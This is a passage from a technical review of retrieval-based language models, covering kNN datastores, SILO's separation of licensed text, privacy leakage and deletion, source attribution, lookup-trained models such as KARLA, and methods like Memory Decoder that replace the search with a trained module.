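The datastore swaps by Khandelwal and colleagues, described earlier, show how well storing text can replace training on it. On Wikipedia, storing 3 billion tokens worked better than training on them (a perplexity of 13.73 against 15.17), and a datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat the model trained on all 3 billion. Adding a datastore of books to the Wikipedia model lowered its perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, which closed 63% of the gap to a model trained on books. The model trained on books also improved slightly, to 10.89, when it had those books in a datastore. Storing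 text was therefore a better substitute for training when the model had already been trained on that kind of text.

These results measure perplexity, so they don't show whether a model can answer questions about the added text, but there is some evidence that it can. BERT-kNN answered more questions about Wikipedia pages from 2020 than BERT did. Min and colleagues tested NPM on TempLAMA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and found that NPM's answers changed to match when they replaced its stored text with a newer version. NPM did better than models with up to 13 billion parameters that could not retrieve text, and about as well as a larger model that read retrieved passages.

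### Keeping restricted text out of the weights

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) used a datastore to separate text by legal risk. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on public-domain text and on permissively licensed software and related text. They put copyrighted or private text in datastores of up to 1 billion entries, where they could later edit or delete it.

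The training text was 59% code and 27% legal documents, so the model predicted most other kinds of text poorly. The researchers compared two ways of using the stored text. One was kNN-LM, and the other was to put the best match from a keyword search in the model's input. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text, served as the reference. The table shows perplexity:

| Test text | SILO alone | With neighbours | With a passage to read | Pythia alone |
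|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code from GitHub | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Product reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 33.7 | 23.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 |

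Retrieving neighbours closed 91% of SILO's average gap to Pythia, while reading a passage closed 27%. The average depends heavily on news, emails and clinical notes, where SILO with neighbours beat Pythia. Such texts often repeat earlier wording, which may explain the large gains. On Wikipedia, the most relevant text for factual questions, neighbours closed about half the gap. Pythia had no datastore in this comparison, and adding neighbours improved its predictions too.

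In the experiments on factual questions, reading passages usually worked better than mixing in neighbours. The opposite result with SILO may be due to its weak base model. When the researchers replaced SILO's predictions with Pythia's, perplexity improved greatly, but replacing the vectors used for the search made little difference. The vectors worked well on unfamiliar text, as Khandelwal and colleagues' hypothesis would suggest. Giving the model a passage to read does not avoid its weak predictions, because it still has to produce every word itself.

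Retrieving neighbours also raised SILO's average accuracy on ten classification tasks from 57.0% to 71.1%, about the same as Pythia's 70.8%. These tasks mostly involved judging opinions or topics, so they did not test factual recall.

To test deletion, Min and colleagues measured perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter novels, using one datastore that included the other six and another that included none of the series. Average perplexity was 17.4 without a datastore, 12.9 with the other six novels stored and 16.5 with them removed. Deleting the six novels eliminated 80% of the datastore's benefit, and the rest came from other books.

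The design does not remove legal risk, because a developer may still need permission to store copyrighted text and the model can still copy from it. The researchers argue only that being able to credit and remove sources would strengthen a fair use defence in the United States.

### Leaks of private text

A user who cannot see a datastore may still be able to extract its contents by prompting the model. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, tested this with about 500,000 emails from employees of the energy company Enron. They prompted the system with words that often come before phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses, then counted how many real ones appeared in the 1,000 most promising outputs. In a second attack, they counted how many of 5,000 outputs closely matched a private text.

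| System | Perplexity on emails | Identifiers recovered | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 trained further on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| GPT-2 with the emails in a datastore | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Both | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Storing the emails in a datastore instead of training on them improved predictions but did not protect the emails. Huang and colleagues conclude that the datastore is the greater privacy risk. It exposed more identifiers than further training did, but produced slightly fewer matching texts.

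Raising λ improved perplexity but leaked more identifiers. Using more neighbours improved perplexity and reduced leakage, because each private entry then had less influence.

Replacing the identifiers with random public ones, in both the datastore and the training text, stopped the first attack completely and raised perplexity only from 16.12 to 16.38. This method works for information that a program can recognise, such as a phone number, but not for a confidential remark in ordinary words.

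### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a datastore entry does not remove information stored in the model's weights. When Huang and colleagues took the version of GPT-2 trained on the emails and swapped its private datastore for Wikipedia text, the number of matching texts fell only from 656 to 561. Deletion was more effective in the Harry Potter experiment because SILO had not trained on the novels.

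Outdated entries can also outweigh new ones. Suppose a datastore has 30 sentences naming a company's previous director and 3 naming the current one. If all 33 are equally close to the question, the previous director gets 91% of the kNN distribution. A developer would have to find and delete the old sentences as well as add new ones.

Even if the datastore contains only updated entries, the base model may assign the old answer too much probability for the retrieved neighbours to outweigh, so outdated facts are hardest to correct when the model is confident in them.

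### Tracing an answer to its source

In a kNN hybrid, a program can calculate how much each stored context contributed to a prediction. In the prediction of Hans Gefors's birthplace, about five sixths of the probability of "Stockholm" came from the neighbours, which can be traced to specific sentences. The rest came from BERT's weights and has no identifiable source sentence.

A stored passage can contribute to a prediction without stating the fact. One of SILO's examples is a passage from the sixth Harry Potter novel about a mass breakout from Azkaban. The closest stored context was a passage from the fourth novel in which a character describes being sent to Azkaban. It helped predict the prison's name but did not mention the breakout.

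Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, used neighbours to trace answers from ordinary models that have read supplied passages. Their program stores a vector and a token for each position in the passages. For each word of the answer, it searches for the nearest entries and gives each a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one member contributes to a group's result:

φ(z) = (1/N) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

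where N is the number of entries, the sum runs over every set S of entries that excludes z, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. In the experiments, v(S) is 1 if the nearest entry in S has the same token as the answer, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the answer is "Ulm" and the passages have three entries:

| Entry | Value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Ulm | 0.83 |
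| Second | Munich | −0.17 |
| Third | Ulm | 0.33 |

The third entry gets some credit because it would predict "Ulm" if the other two were absent. The "Munich" entry gets a negative value because it would keep the third entry from predicting "Ulm" if the nearest entry were absent.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method identified the right passage for 92.5% of marked answer words on the QuoteSum test, compared with 83.9% for a method that only compares hidden vectors. On Natural Questions, its five highest-ranked sentences included 52.8% of the correct source sentences, barely more than the 52.3% for ContextCite, which estimates how much each sentence affects the answer.

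TokenShapley can trace an answer only to the supplied passages, not to the model's training text. It also measures which entries would predict the answer in a nearest-neighbour vote, but the model may have relied on something else. When Xiao and colleagues removed the sentences it selected, the log probability of Llama's news summaries fell by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for the sentences ContextCite selected. ContextCite has an advantage here because it optimises this measure directly.

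### Models trained to look facts up

Some recent models have a database of facts and learn during training when to consult it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built one as follows:

1. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents. The researchers used these examples to train a smaller model, which marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
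2. Each fact became a database entry with an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. There were 54.6 million entries.
3. A program inserted the matching lookup and its result into the text just before each fact.
4. The researchers trained a new model on this text, without training it to predict the results of the lookups.

The training loss is:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

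where mₜ is 0 for the tokens of a lookup's result and 1 for almost all others. The model therefore learns to write a lookup and use the result, with little incentive to memorise it. When the model writes a lookup during use, a program finds the most similar entry and inserts its value.

The table compares models on biographies and on two sets of short questions. Biographies are scored by the share of statements that a trusted source supports. PopQA here covers only less popular entities.

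| | Biographies | TREx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Limited memory model, same size | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The gain was largest for less popular entities, on which the small model with lookups did much better than Llama-2-7B. The researchers also compared a limited memory model with GPT-2, both with 355 million parameters, and gave GPT-2 four Wikipedia articles as context. GPT-2 scored 75.8 on TREx and 37.5 on PopQA, while the limited memory model scored 58.7 and 52.0.

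The lookups help less with questions that require several facts. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports that the 382-million-parameter model scored 25.6% on PopQA but only 1.1% on HotpotQA under a different test procedure. A standard model of similar size with keyword search scored 3.3% on PopQA and 1.5% on HotpotQA.

Deletion works better in limited memory language models than in kNN hybrids because the weights store fewer of the facts. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) deleted facts, including entries with alternative names, in 12,228 tests. With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases. With lookups on, it did so in 0.7% of cases with the original database and 13.6% with databases that contained similar entries leading to the same answer. For example, an entry about the seat of the US government can reveal the country's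 capital.

The 0.11% probably understates how much factual knowledge the weights contain. Zhao and colleagues found that their model still scored 38.5% on TREx without its database, although some of those answers may have been guesses. A model trained to rely on lookups may also answer badly without them, even when it has learned the fact.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this design more like a kNN datastore. The keys are hidden vectors and the values are phrases from the text, each linked to its source document. The Wikipedia version has about 240 million entries, or one for every 12 tokens or so. During training, the model learns to produce similar vectors for a fact in running text and for a question about it, which addresses a weakness of ordinary kNN keys. When generating text, it inserts the single best match instead of averaging probabilities.

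A Co-LMLM model with 360 million parameters scored about the same as GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA Verified and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with Claude is a poor measure of knowledge because Claude declined to answer most of these questions in Epoch AI's tests.

### Adding lookups to an existing model

Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, fine-tuned existing Qwen3 models to use YAGO, a database of 109 million facts, rather than training a model from scratch. They gave each of 99 relations its own token and had GPT-5 mini write about 37,000 training paragraphs containing lookups. If a lookup fails, the model relies on its weights instead, and the output shows that it did.

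KARLA raised the smallest model's score on less popular PopQA entities from 16.4% to 78.6%. This model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, scored 54.5% when its input included the database facts about the entity instead. On biographies, including the facts in the input worked slightly better than KARLA at three of the four model sizes.

Favourable conditions helped the PopQA result. The researchers replaced ambiguous names with Wikipedia titles, and the system added a short description of each entity to the question. Without the descriptions, the score fell to 56.0%. The researchers argue that descriptions help the model choose a lookup, but a description such as "English politician" could also give away the answer to a question about someone's occupation.

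KARLA's clearest advantage was in handling changed facts. Crespin and colleagues took 400 entities and replaced all the facts about each with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population and area. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model gave the new answer:

| | KARLA | Reading the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Least popular quarter of entities | 97.3% | 89.1% |
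| Most popular quarter | 95.6% | 77.8% |
| All | 96.1% | 87.3% |

When the model read the new facts, it sometimes still gave its memorised answer, especially for well-known entities. KARLA mostly avoided this because it inserts the database value directly into the answer. A kNN hybrid mixes the base model's output into every prediction, so it can still give the memorised answer.

These designs require preparation that a kNN datastore does not:

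| | Training | To add new information |
|---|---|---|
| kNN datastore | None | Run the base model over any text |
| Limited memory model | From scratch | Enter it as an entity, relation and value |
| Co-LMLM | From scratch | Mark the facts in a text, then run the model over it |
| KARLA | Fine-tuning | Enter it under one of the existing relations |

KARLA also must identify which entity a name refers to before it can look anything up, and it needs further training to handle a new type of relation. Its database can store a treaty's date but not an account of why the negotiations nearly failed. A kNN datastore could include that account as ordinary text.

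## The cost of searching, and trained modules that replace the search

RAG typically searches once per question, before the model starts its answer. kNN-LM searches for every token, so an answer of 100 tokens takes 100 searches, one after another.

BERT-kNN fills a single blank and needs only one vector search per question. Even so, Kassner and Schütze's unoptimised code took about 2 seconds per question.

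### Measured speeds

He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, timed kNN-LM with its WikiText-103 datastore on 32 CPU cores and one GPU. The base model alone processed 3,847 tokens per second and kNN-LM processed 277, so searching took about 93% of the time. Speed was the same with 8 neighbours as with 1,024. When the program read full-precision keys from disk to recalculate the distances, it processed less than one token per second.

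Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, found a much smaller slowdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B. kNN-LM took 2.17 times as long as the base model, and RAG took 1.51 times. Their RAG system ran a keyword search every four tokens, so a system that searches once per question would spend less time searching.

The two slowdowns for kNN-LM probably differ because the base models took different amounts of time per token. He and colleagues used a model with about a sixth as many parameters, and they scored existing text, which a model can process many tokens at a time. Searching takes up a larger share of the total time when the base model is faster.

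### Fewer searches and a smaller datastore

He et al. tested three ways to make kNN-LM faster. One was to skip searches that are unlikely to help. In 61% of searches on validation text, the neighbours gave the right token less probability than the base model did, which made the prediction worse.

To decide which searches to skip, they trained a small network to choose λ for each token before any search. Its inputs include the hidden vector, how confident the base model is, and how many different words follow the last few words in the training text. Training maximises:

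(1/T) Σ [log p(wₜ) − a·λₜ]

where T is the number of tokens, p(wₜ) is the probability that the mixture gives the right token, and a sets the size of a penalty on λ. The penalty pushes λ towards zero wherever the neighbours add little. The program then skips the searches with the lowest λ and uses the base model's prediction alone. Skipping half of them left perplexity almost unchanged.

The second method goes through the datastore and merges each entry with any of its nearest neighbours that have the same value. The merged entry keeps a count of the entries it represents, and the kNN distribution multiplies its weight by that count. Random deletion worked less well than merging, but better than two more elaborate methods. For factual recall, merging also looks safer than random deletion, because it removes an entry only if a similar one with the same value remains, so a fact stated once would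 usually survive.

The third method shortens the keys with principal component analysis, which transforms vectors so that the first few numbers capture most of the variation and the rest can be dropped. Cutting the keys from 1,024 numbers to 512 made the search faster and improved perplexity. With keys of fewer than 128 numbers, predictions that used the datastore were worse than the base model's own.

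| | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.66 | 3,847 |
| kNN-LM | 16.65 | 277 |
| Skipping half of the searches | 16.67 | 530 |
| Merging away 40% of the entries | 16.86 | 446 |
| Halving the length of the keys | 16.40 | 991 |
| All three | 16.67 | 1,835 |

With all three, kNN-LM ran 6.6 times as fast as before, but still at less than half the speed of the base model.

Skipping searches helped much less when the base model was weak. He et al. gave a model trained on news a datastore of legal text, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 106.56 to 12.64, but they could skip only 10% of the searches without a noticeable loss in performance. The same problem could arise with factual questions, since the model most needs help with the tokens that state the answer.

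### Following the stored text

Alon, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval*, avoided searches by using the order of the stored text. In their method, RetoMaton, each entry also has a pointer to the entry for the next token in the same document. The program works as follows:

1. It searches for neighbours and produces a token in the usual way.
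2. It keeps the neighbours whose value matches that token and follows their pointers to the next entries.
3. It computes the distances from the new query vector to those entries and forms the kNN distribution from them, without a search.
4. If the pointers lead to too few places, it runs a new search.

Suppose one neighbour comes from the sentence "The U.S. president is Joe Biden" and has the value "is". If the model produces "is", the pointer leads to the entry for "Joe".

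With pointers alone, the program can only continue a stored sentence word for word. Alon and colleagues therefore grouped the 103 million entries into 1 million clusters with similar keys, and let the entries in a cluster share their pointers. The program can then start with "The 46th president of the U.S. is" from one sentence and continue with "Joe Biden" from another.

RetoMaton skipped 81% of the searches on WikiText-103 with no loss in perplexity compared with kNN-LM. When it searched for every token, the pointers lowered perplexity from 16.65 to 16.08, presumably because a passage that has just predicted the right token is likely to predict the next one too. On legal text, perplexity fell from 12.34 to 10.49, then rose only slowly as RetoMaton skipped more searches. RetoMaton works better with a weak base model than the network that skips searches does, because stored entries still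 contribute to every prediction.

The time saved by skipping searches depends on the hardware. When the search ran on CPUs, almost every skipped search saved time. On a GPU, where searching is faster, the program had to skip about a third of the searches before the time saved exceeded the extra work of following pointers and clusters. The timing tests kept the datastore in memory, which is impractical for much larger collections.

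Some of the savings came from repeated text. In one case, RetoMaton followed a passage of more than 200 tokens because two articles about silent films from 1910 were nearly identical. Pointers save fewer searches on a factual answer, which needs a search for its first token and may end two or three tokens later. Alon and colleagues measured only perplexity, so it is unknown whether pointers would make answers more accurate. Pointers might prevent some errors in which the neighbours complete one person's first name with another's surname.

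### Training a network to imitate the neighbours

In 2025, researchers in Shanghai published two methods that need no search when the model answers a question. Cao and colleagues introduced Memory Decoder, and Wei and colleagues introduced MLP Memory. Both train a network to predict what the kNN distribution would be:

1. A program builds a datastore from the chosen text.
2. For every context in that text, it finds the nearest neighbours and saves the resulting kNN distribution. It leaves out the context's own entry, which would be at distance zero and would give away the next token.
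3. The network learns to produce the saved distribution from the context alone.

After training, the developer can delete the datastore.

The training loss has two parts:

L = β·KL(p_kNN ‖ p_net) + (1 − β)·[−log p_net(w)]

where p_net is the network's distribution, w is the token that actually came next, and β is 0.5 for Memory Decoder and 0.4 for MLP Memory. The second part is the ordinary next-token loss. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network is from the neighbours:

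KL(p_kNN ‖ p_net) = Σ p_kNN(y) log(p_kNN(y) / p_net(y))

Suppose the neighbours give "Ulm" 0.57 and "Munich" 0.43, the network gives them 0.40 and 0.30, and the text continues with "Ulm". The divergence is 0.36 and the next-token loss is 0.92, so with β = 0.5 the total is 0.64.

Cao and colleagues tried several alternatives to KL divergence, and all worked less well. A token that no neighbour has (p_kNN = 0) adds nothing to the KL sum, so the network learns to avoid such tokens only because probability assigned to them is not available for the others. The formula therefore does not support Cao and colleagues' suggestion that KL divergence succeeds because it heavily penalises probability on these tokens.

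To answer a question, the program mixes the network's distribution with the base model's using the usual interpolation formula, with p_net in place of p_kNN. The network gives every token some probability, whereas the retrieved neighbours can give the right token zero.

### Memory Decoder and MLP Memory compared

The two networks differ mainly in their input:

| | Memory Decoder | MLP Memory |
|---|---|---|
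| Input | The text so far | One hidden vector from the base model |
| Network | A small transformer | Feed-forward layers without attention |
| Parameters | 124 million or more | About 1 billion, plus word vectors |
| Works with | Any model with the same vocabulary | The base model it was trained with |
| Time relative to base model | 1.28 times | 1.2 times |

MLP Memory can work without attention because the base model's vector already summarises the earlier text. In tests with three sizes of GPT-2, Wei and colleagues got the best results with a vector taken about 70% of the way through the base model's layers, whereas the best keys for kNN-LM come from the last layer.

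A Memory Decoder takes the text itself as input, so several models can share one. Cao and colleagues trained modules of 0.5 billion parameters for medical, financial and legal text, and added them to 11 Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With the modules, the average perplexity of the smallest Qwen2.5 model fell from 14.30 to 4.06, lower than the largest model's 5.85 without them. To use the modules with Llama models, which have a different vocabulary, they replaced the input and output layers and retrained with 10% of the original computation.

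Wei and colleagues compared MLP Memory's speed with that of searching 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. MLP Memory produced its first token 5.6 times faster than kNN-LM and 2.5 times faster than RAG with five documents. It then generated about 6 times as many tokens per second as kNN-LM and 1.5 times as many as RAG. kNN-LM was this slow even with its keys shortened from 4,096 numbers to 256. Adding more text would slow the search further, but would not slow a trained network of a fixed size.

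### How much the imitation contributes

Cao and colleagues also tested a single Memory Decoder of 124 million parameters with four sizes of GPT-2. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-103. The module in the third row is the same size but had only ordinary next-token training on that text.

| | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 24.89 | 18.29 | 15.80 | 14.39 |
| with kNN-LM | 15.62 | 12.95 | 12.21 | 11.30 |
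| with an ordinary module | 15.95 | 14.26 | 13.13 | 12.30 |
| with Memory Decoder | 13.36 | 12.25 | 11.53 | 10.93 |

Memory Decoder did better than the search it imitates, but the ordinary module, which did not learn from the neighbours, achieved about 70% of Memory Decoder's average improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from adding a second model trained on the right kind of text, and the rest came from learning from the neighbours.

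The comparison with kNN-LM also favoured Memory Decoder, because the researchers tuned Memory Decoder's share of the prediction for each base model, between 0.55 and 0.80, but fixed kNN-LM's share, λ, at 0.25. Khandelwal and colleagues had found that a much higher λ works better when the base model is poorly suited to the text.

MLP Memory gave similar results. With 221 million parameters, it lowered GPT-2 large's perplexity from 15.81 to 11.41. A version more than three times as large lowered it to 11.25.

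Cao and colleagues published examples of individual predictions, with the probability of the right token from each source:

| Text so far | Right token | GPT-2 | Neighbours | Memory Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ... actors Mark Strong and Derek | Jacobi | 0.12% | 9.39% | 68.94% |
| The launch of HMS Dreadnought in | 1906 | 1.57% | 40.62% | 98.65% |
| ... had a guest-starring role | on | 45.51% | 8.07% | 40.11% |

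In the first two examples, the module recalled a name and a date that GPT-2 almost missed. In the third, its prediction stayed close to GPT-2's on an ordinary word, where the neighbours helped little.

Memory Decoder also assigned far higher probabilities to "Jacobi" and "1906" than the neighbours did, so imitating them cannot fully explain its predictions. The next-token half of the loss probably contributed, because a network can lower it by memorising its training text. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate the method's strengths, so the examples do not show how often it recalls a fact.

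### Larger modules

In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei and colleagues trained modules of up to 6.9 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The largest raised Pythia-410M's average score on 17 tests from 29.86 to 37.34, slightly above the 37.24 of Pythia-12B, which has more parameters than the small model and the module combined.

This result is weak evidence about the effect of imitating neighbours, because the researchers started the module from Pythia-6.9B, a large model that scores 36.30 without any help and so accounts for most of the performance. When they added the module to Pythia-6.9B itself, the average rose by 1.5 points. Exact match rose from 22.2% to 25.6% on TriviaQA and from 4.7% to 6.3% on Natural Questions. Some of this gain may come from the module's additional training rather than from the neighbours.

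A test on specialised text separates the two effects. The researchers added modules of 1.7 billion parameters to a Qwen3 model of the same size, and gave an ordinary module the same text and the same amount of computation:

| | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 5.4 | 26.9 |
| with an ordinary module | 13.0 | 29.1 |
| with a module that imitates neighbours | 23.2 | 30.8 |

Imitation helped clearly on the biology tasks and slightly on the legal ones. The biology module was trained on instructions and answers for the same benchmark, so its gain does not show how well such modules recall facts from ordinary text.

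The biology module also matched its targets closely. Its most likely token was the same as the neighbours' in 86.6% of 1,024 contexts. These contexts came from the training data, so agreement on new text could be lower.

### Tests by another group

Han and colleagues tested both methods with Mistral-7B while developing an alternative called ResMem. They trained each module on English Wikipedia and asked 38,627 questions from five sets, including Natural Questions and PopQA. The table shows average exact match, then how many of Mistral's wrong answers each module corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. The counts use one interpolation weight for all the questions, while the averages use a separate weight for each set.

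| | Exact match | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.91 | | |
| with Memory Decoder | 26.09 | 124 | 138 |
| with MLP Memory | 26.38 | 633 | 482 |
| with ResMem | 26.74 | 704 | 381 |

MLP Memory's gain of 0.5 points in Han and colleagues' test is far below the 3.9 points Wei and colleagues reported for the same base model. Han and colleagues trained it for one pass over the text instead of five, used a slightly different group of question sets, and had an interest in showing that their own method was better. Still, the result suggests these modules do not reliably produce large gains on factual questions.

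The spoiled answers may be due to overconfident training targets, since a network trained to put nearly all the probability on one token can override a correct answer. In the kNN distributions from Wikipedia, a single token had at least 95% of the probability in 87% of contexts, compared with 22% of contexts for Mistral's own predictions.

ResMem takes its targets from the base model instead of from neighbours. The base model reads passages from a keyword search together with the training text, and a network learns how those passages change its predictions. The network then adds this correction to the base model's scores:

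p = softmax(z + γ·s)

where z holds the base model's scores for each token before they become probabilities, s holds the network's corrections, and γ sets their strength. Preparing the targets needs no datastore of vectors, which reduced the storage for about 1/64 of Wikipedia from 602 GiB to 32 GiB.

It is less certain that learning a correction is better than learning a separate prediction. When Han and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same passage-based targets, token F1 differed by only 0.12 points, which could be chance.

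Their results again show that perplexity is a poor guide to factual recall. On Wikipedia text, MLP Memory had a lower perplexity than ResMem (7.44 against 8.66), but it answered fewer questions correctly.

Han and colleagues confirmed that MLP Memory slows the model only slightly, adding about 9% to Mistral's running time. Memory Decoder added 64%, compared with the 28% that Cao and colleagues had measured with a different base model. Memory Decoder has fewer parameters than MLP Memory, but it runs each token through 28 transformer layers, while MLP Memory has eight simpler layers.

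*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) combines the two approaches, with one module that reads the base model's hidden vector and another that reads the tokens.

### What a trained module gives up

When a trained module replaces the search, a developer can no longer correct a fact by editing a row in the datastore, and a user can no longer see which passage supported an answer. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, notes that memory held in a model's weights can be efficient but is often less transparent and harder to edit safely.

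A developer can still remove or replace a whole module. If medicine and law have separate modules, for example, the developer can withdraw one without affecting the other. Removing a single document from a module would generally require retraining that module.

The modules memorise their training text, which is a risk when that text is private. When Wei and colleagues gave their biology module the first eight tokens of answers from its training data, it reproduced the next 16 exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a model with ordinary training on the same text. They present this as a sign that the module retains what it learned, but such memorisation would also let a user extract confidential records from a module trained on them.

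Training a module to replace the search also requires a datastore and one search of it for every token in the training text. A collection of 5 billion tokens needs 5 billion searches, as many as kNN-LM would run to write 500 million answers of ten tokens each. These searches can run in large batches, so each takes less computation, but a system with few users might never save as much computation as the preparation used. After the searches, training MLP Memory takes about as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model once on the same text. Wei and colleagues used 256 GPUs for their experiments with the Pile.

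New text brings some of these costs back, since the developer has to compute new kNN distributions and train the module further.
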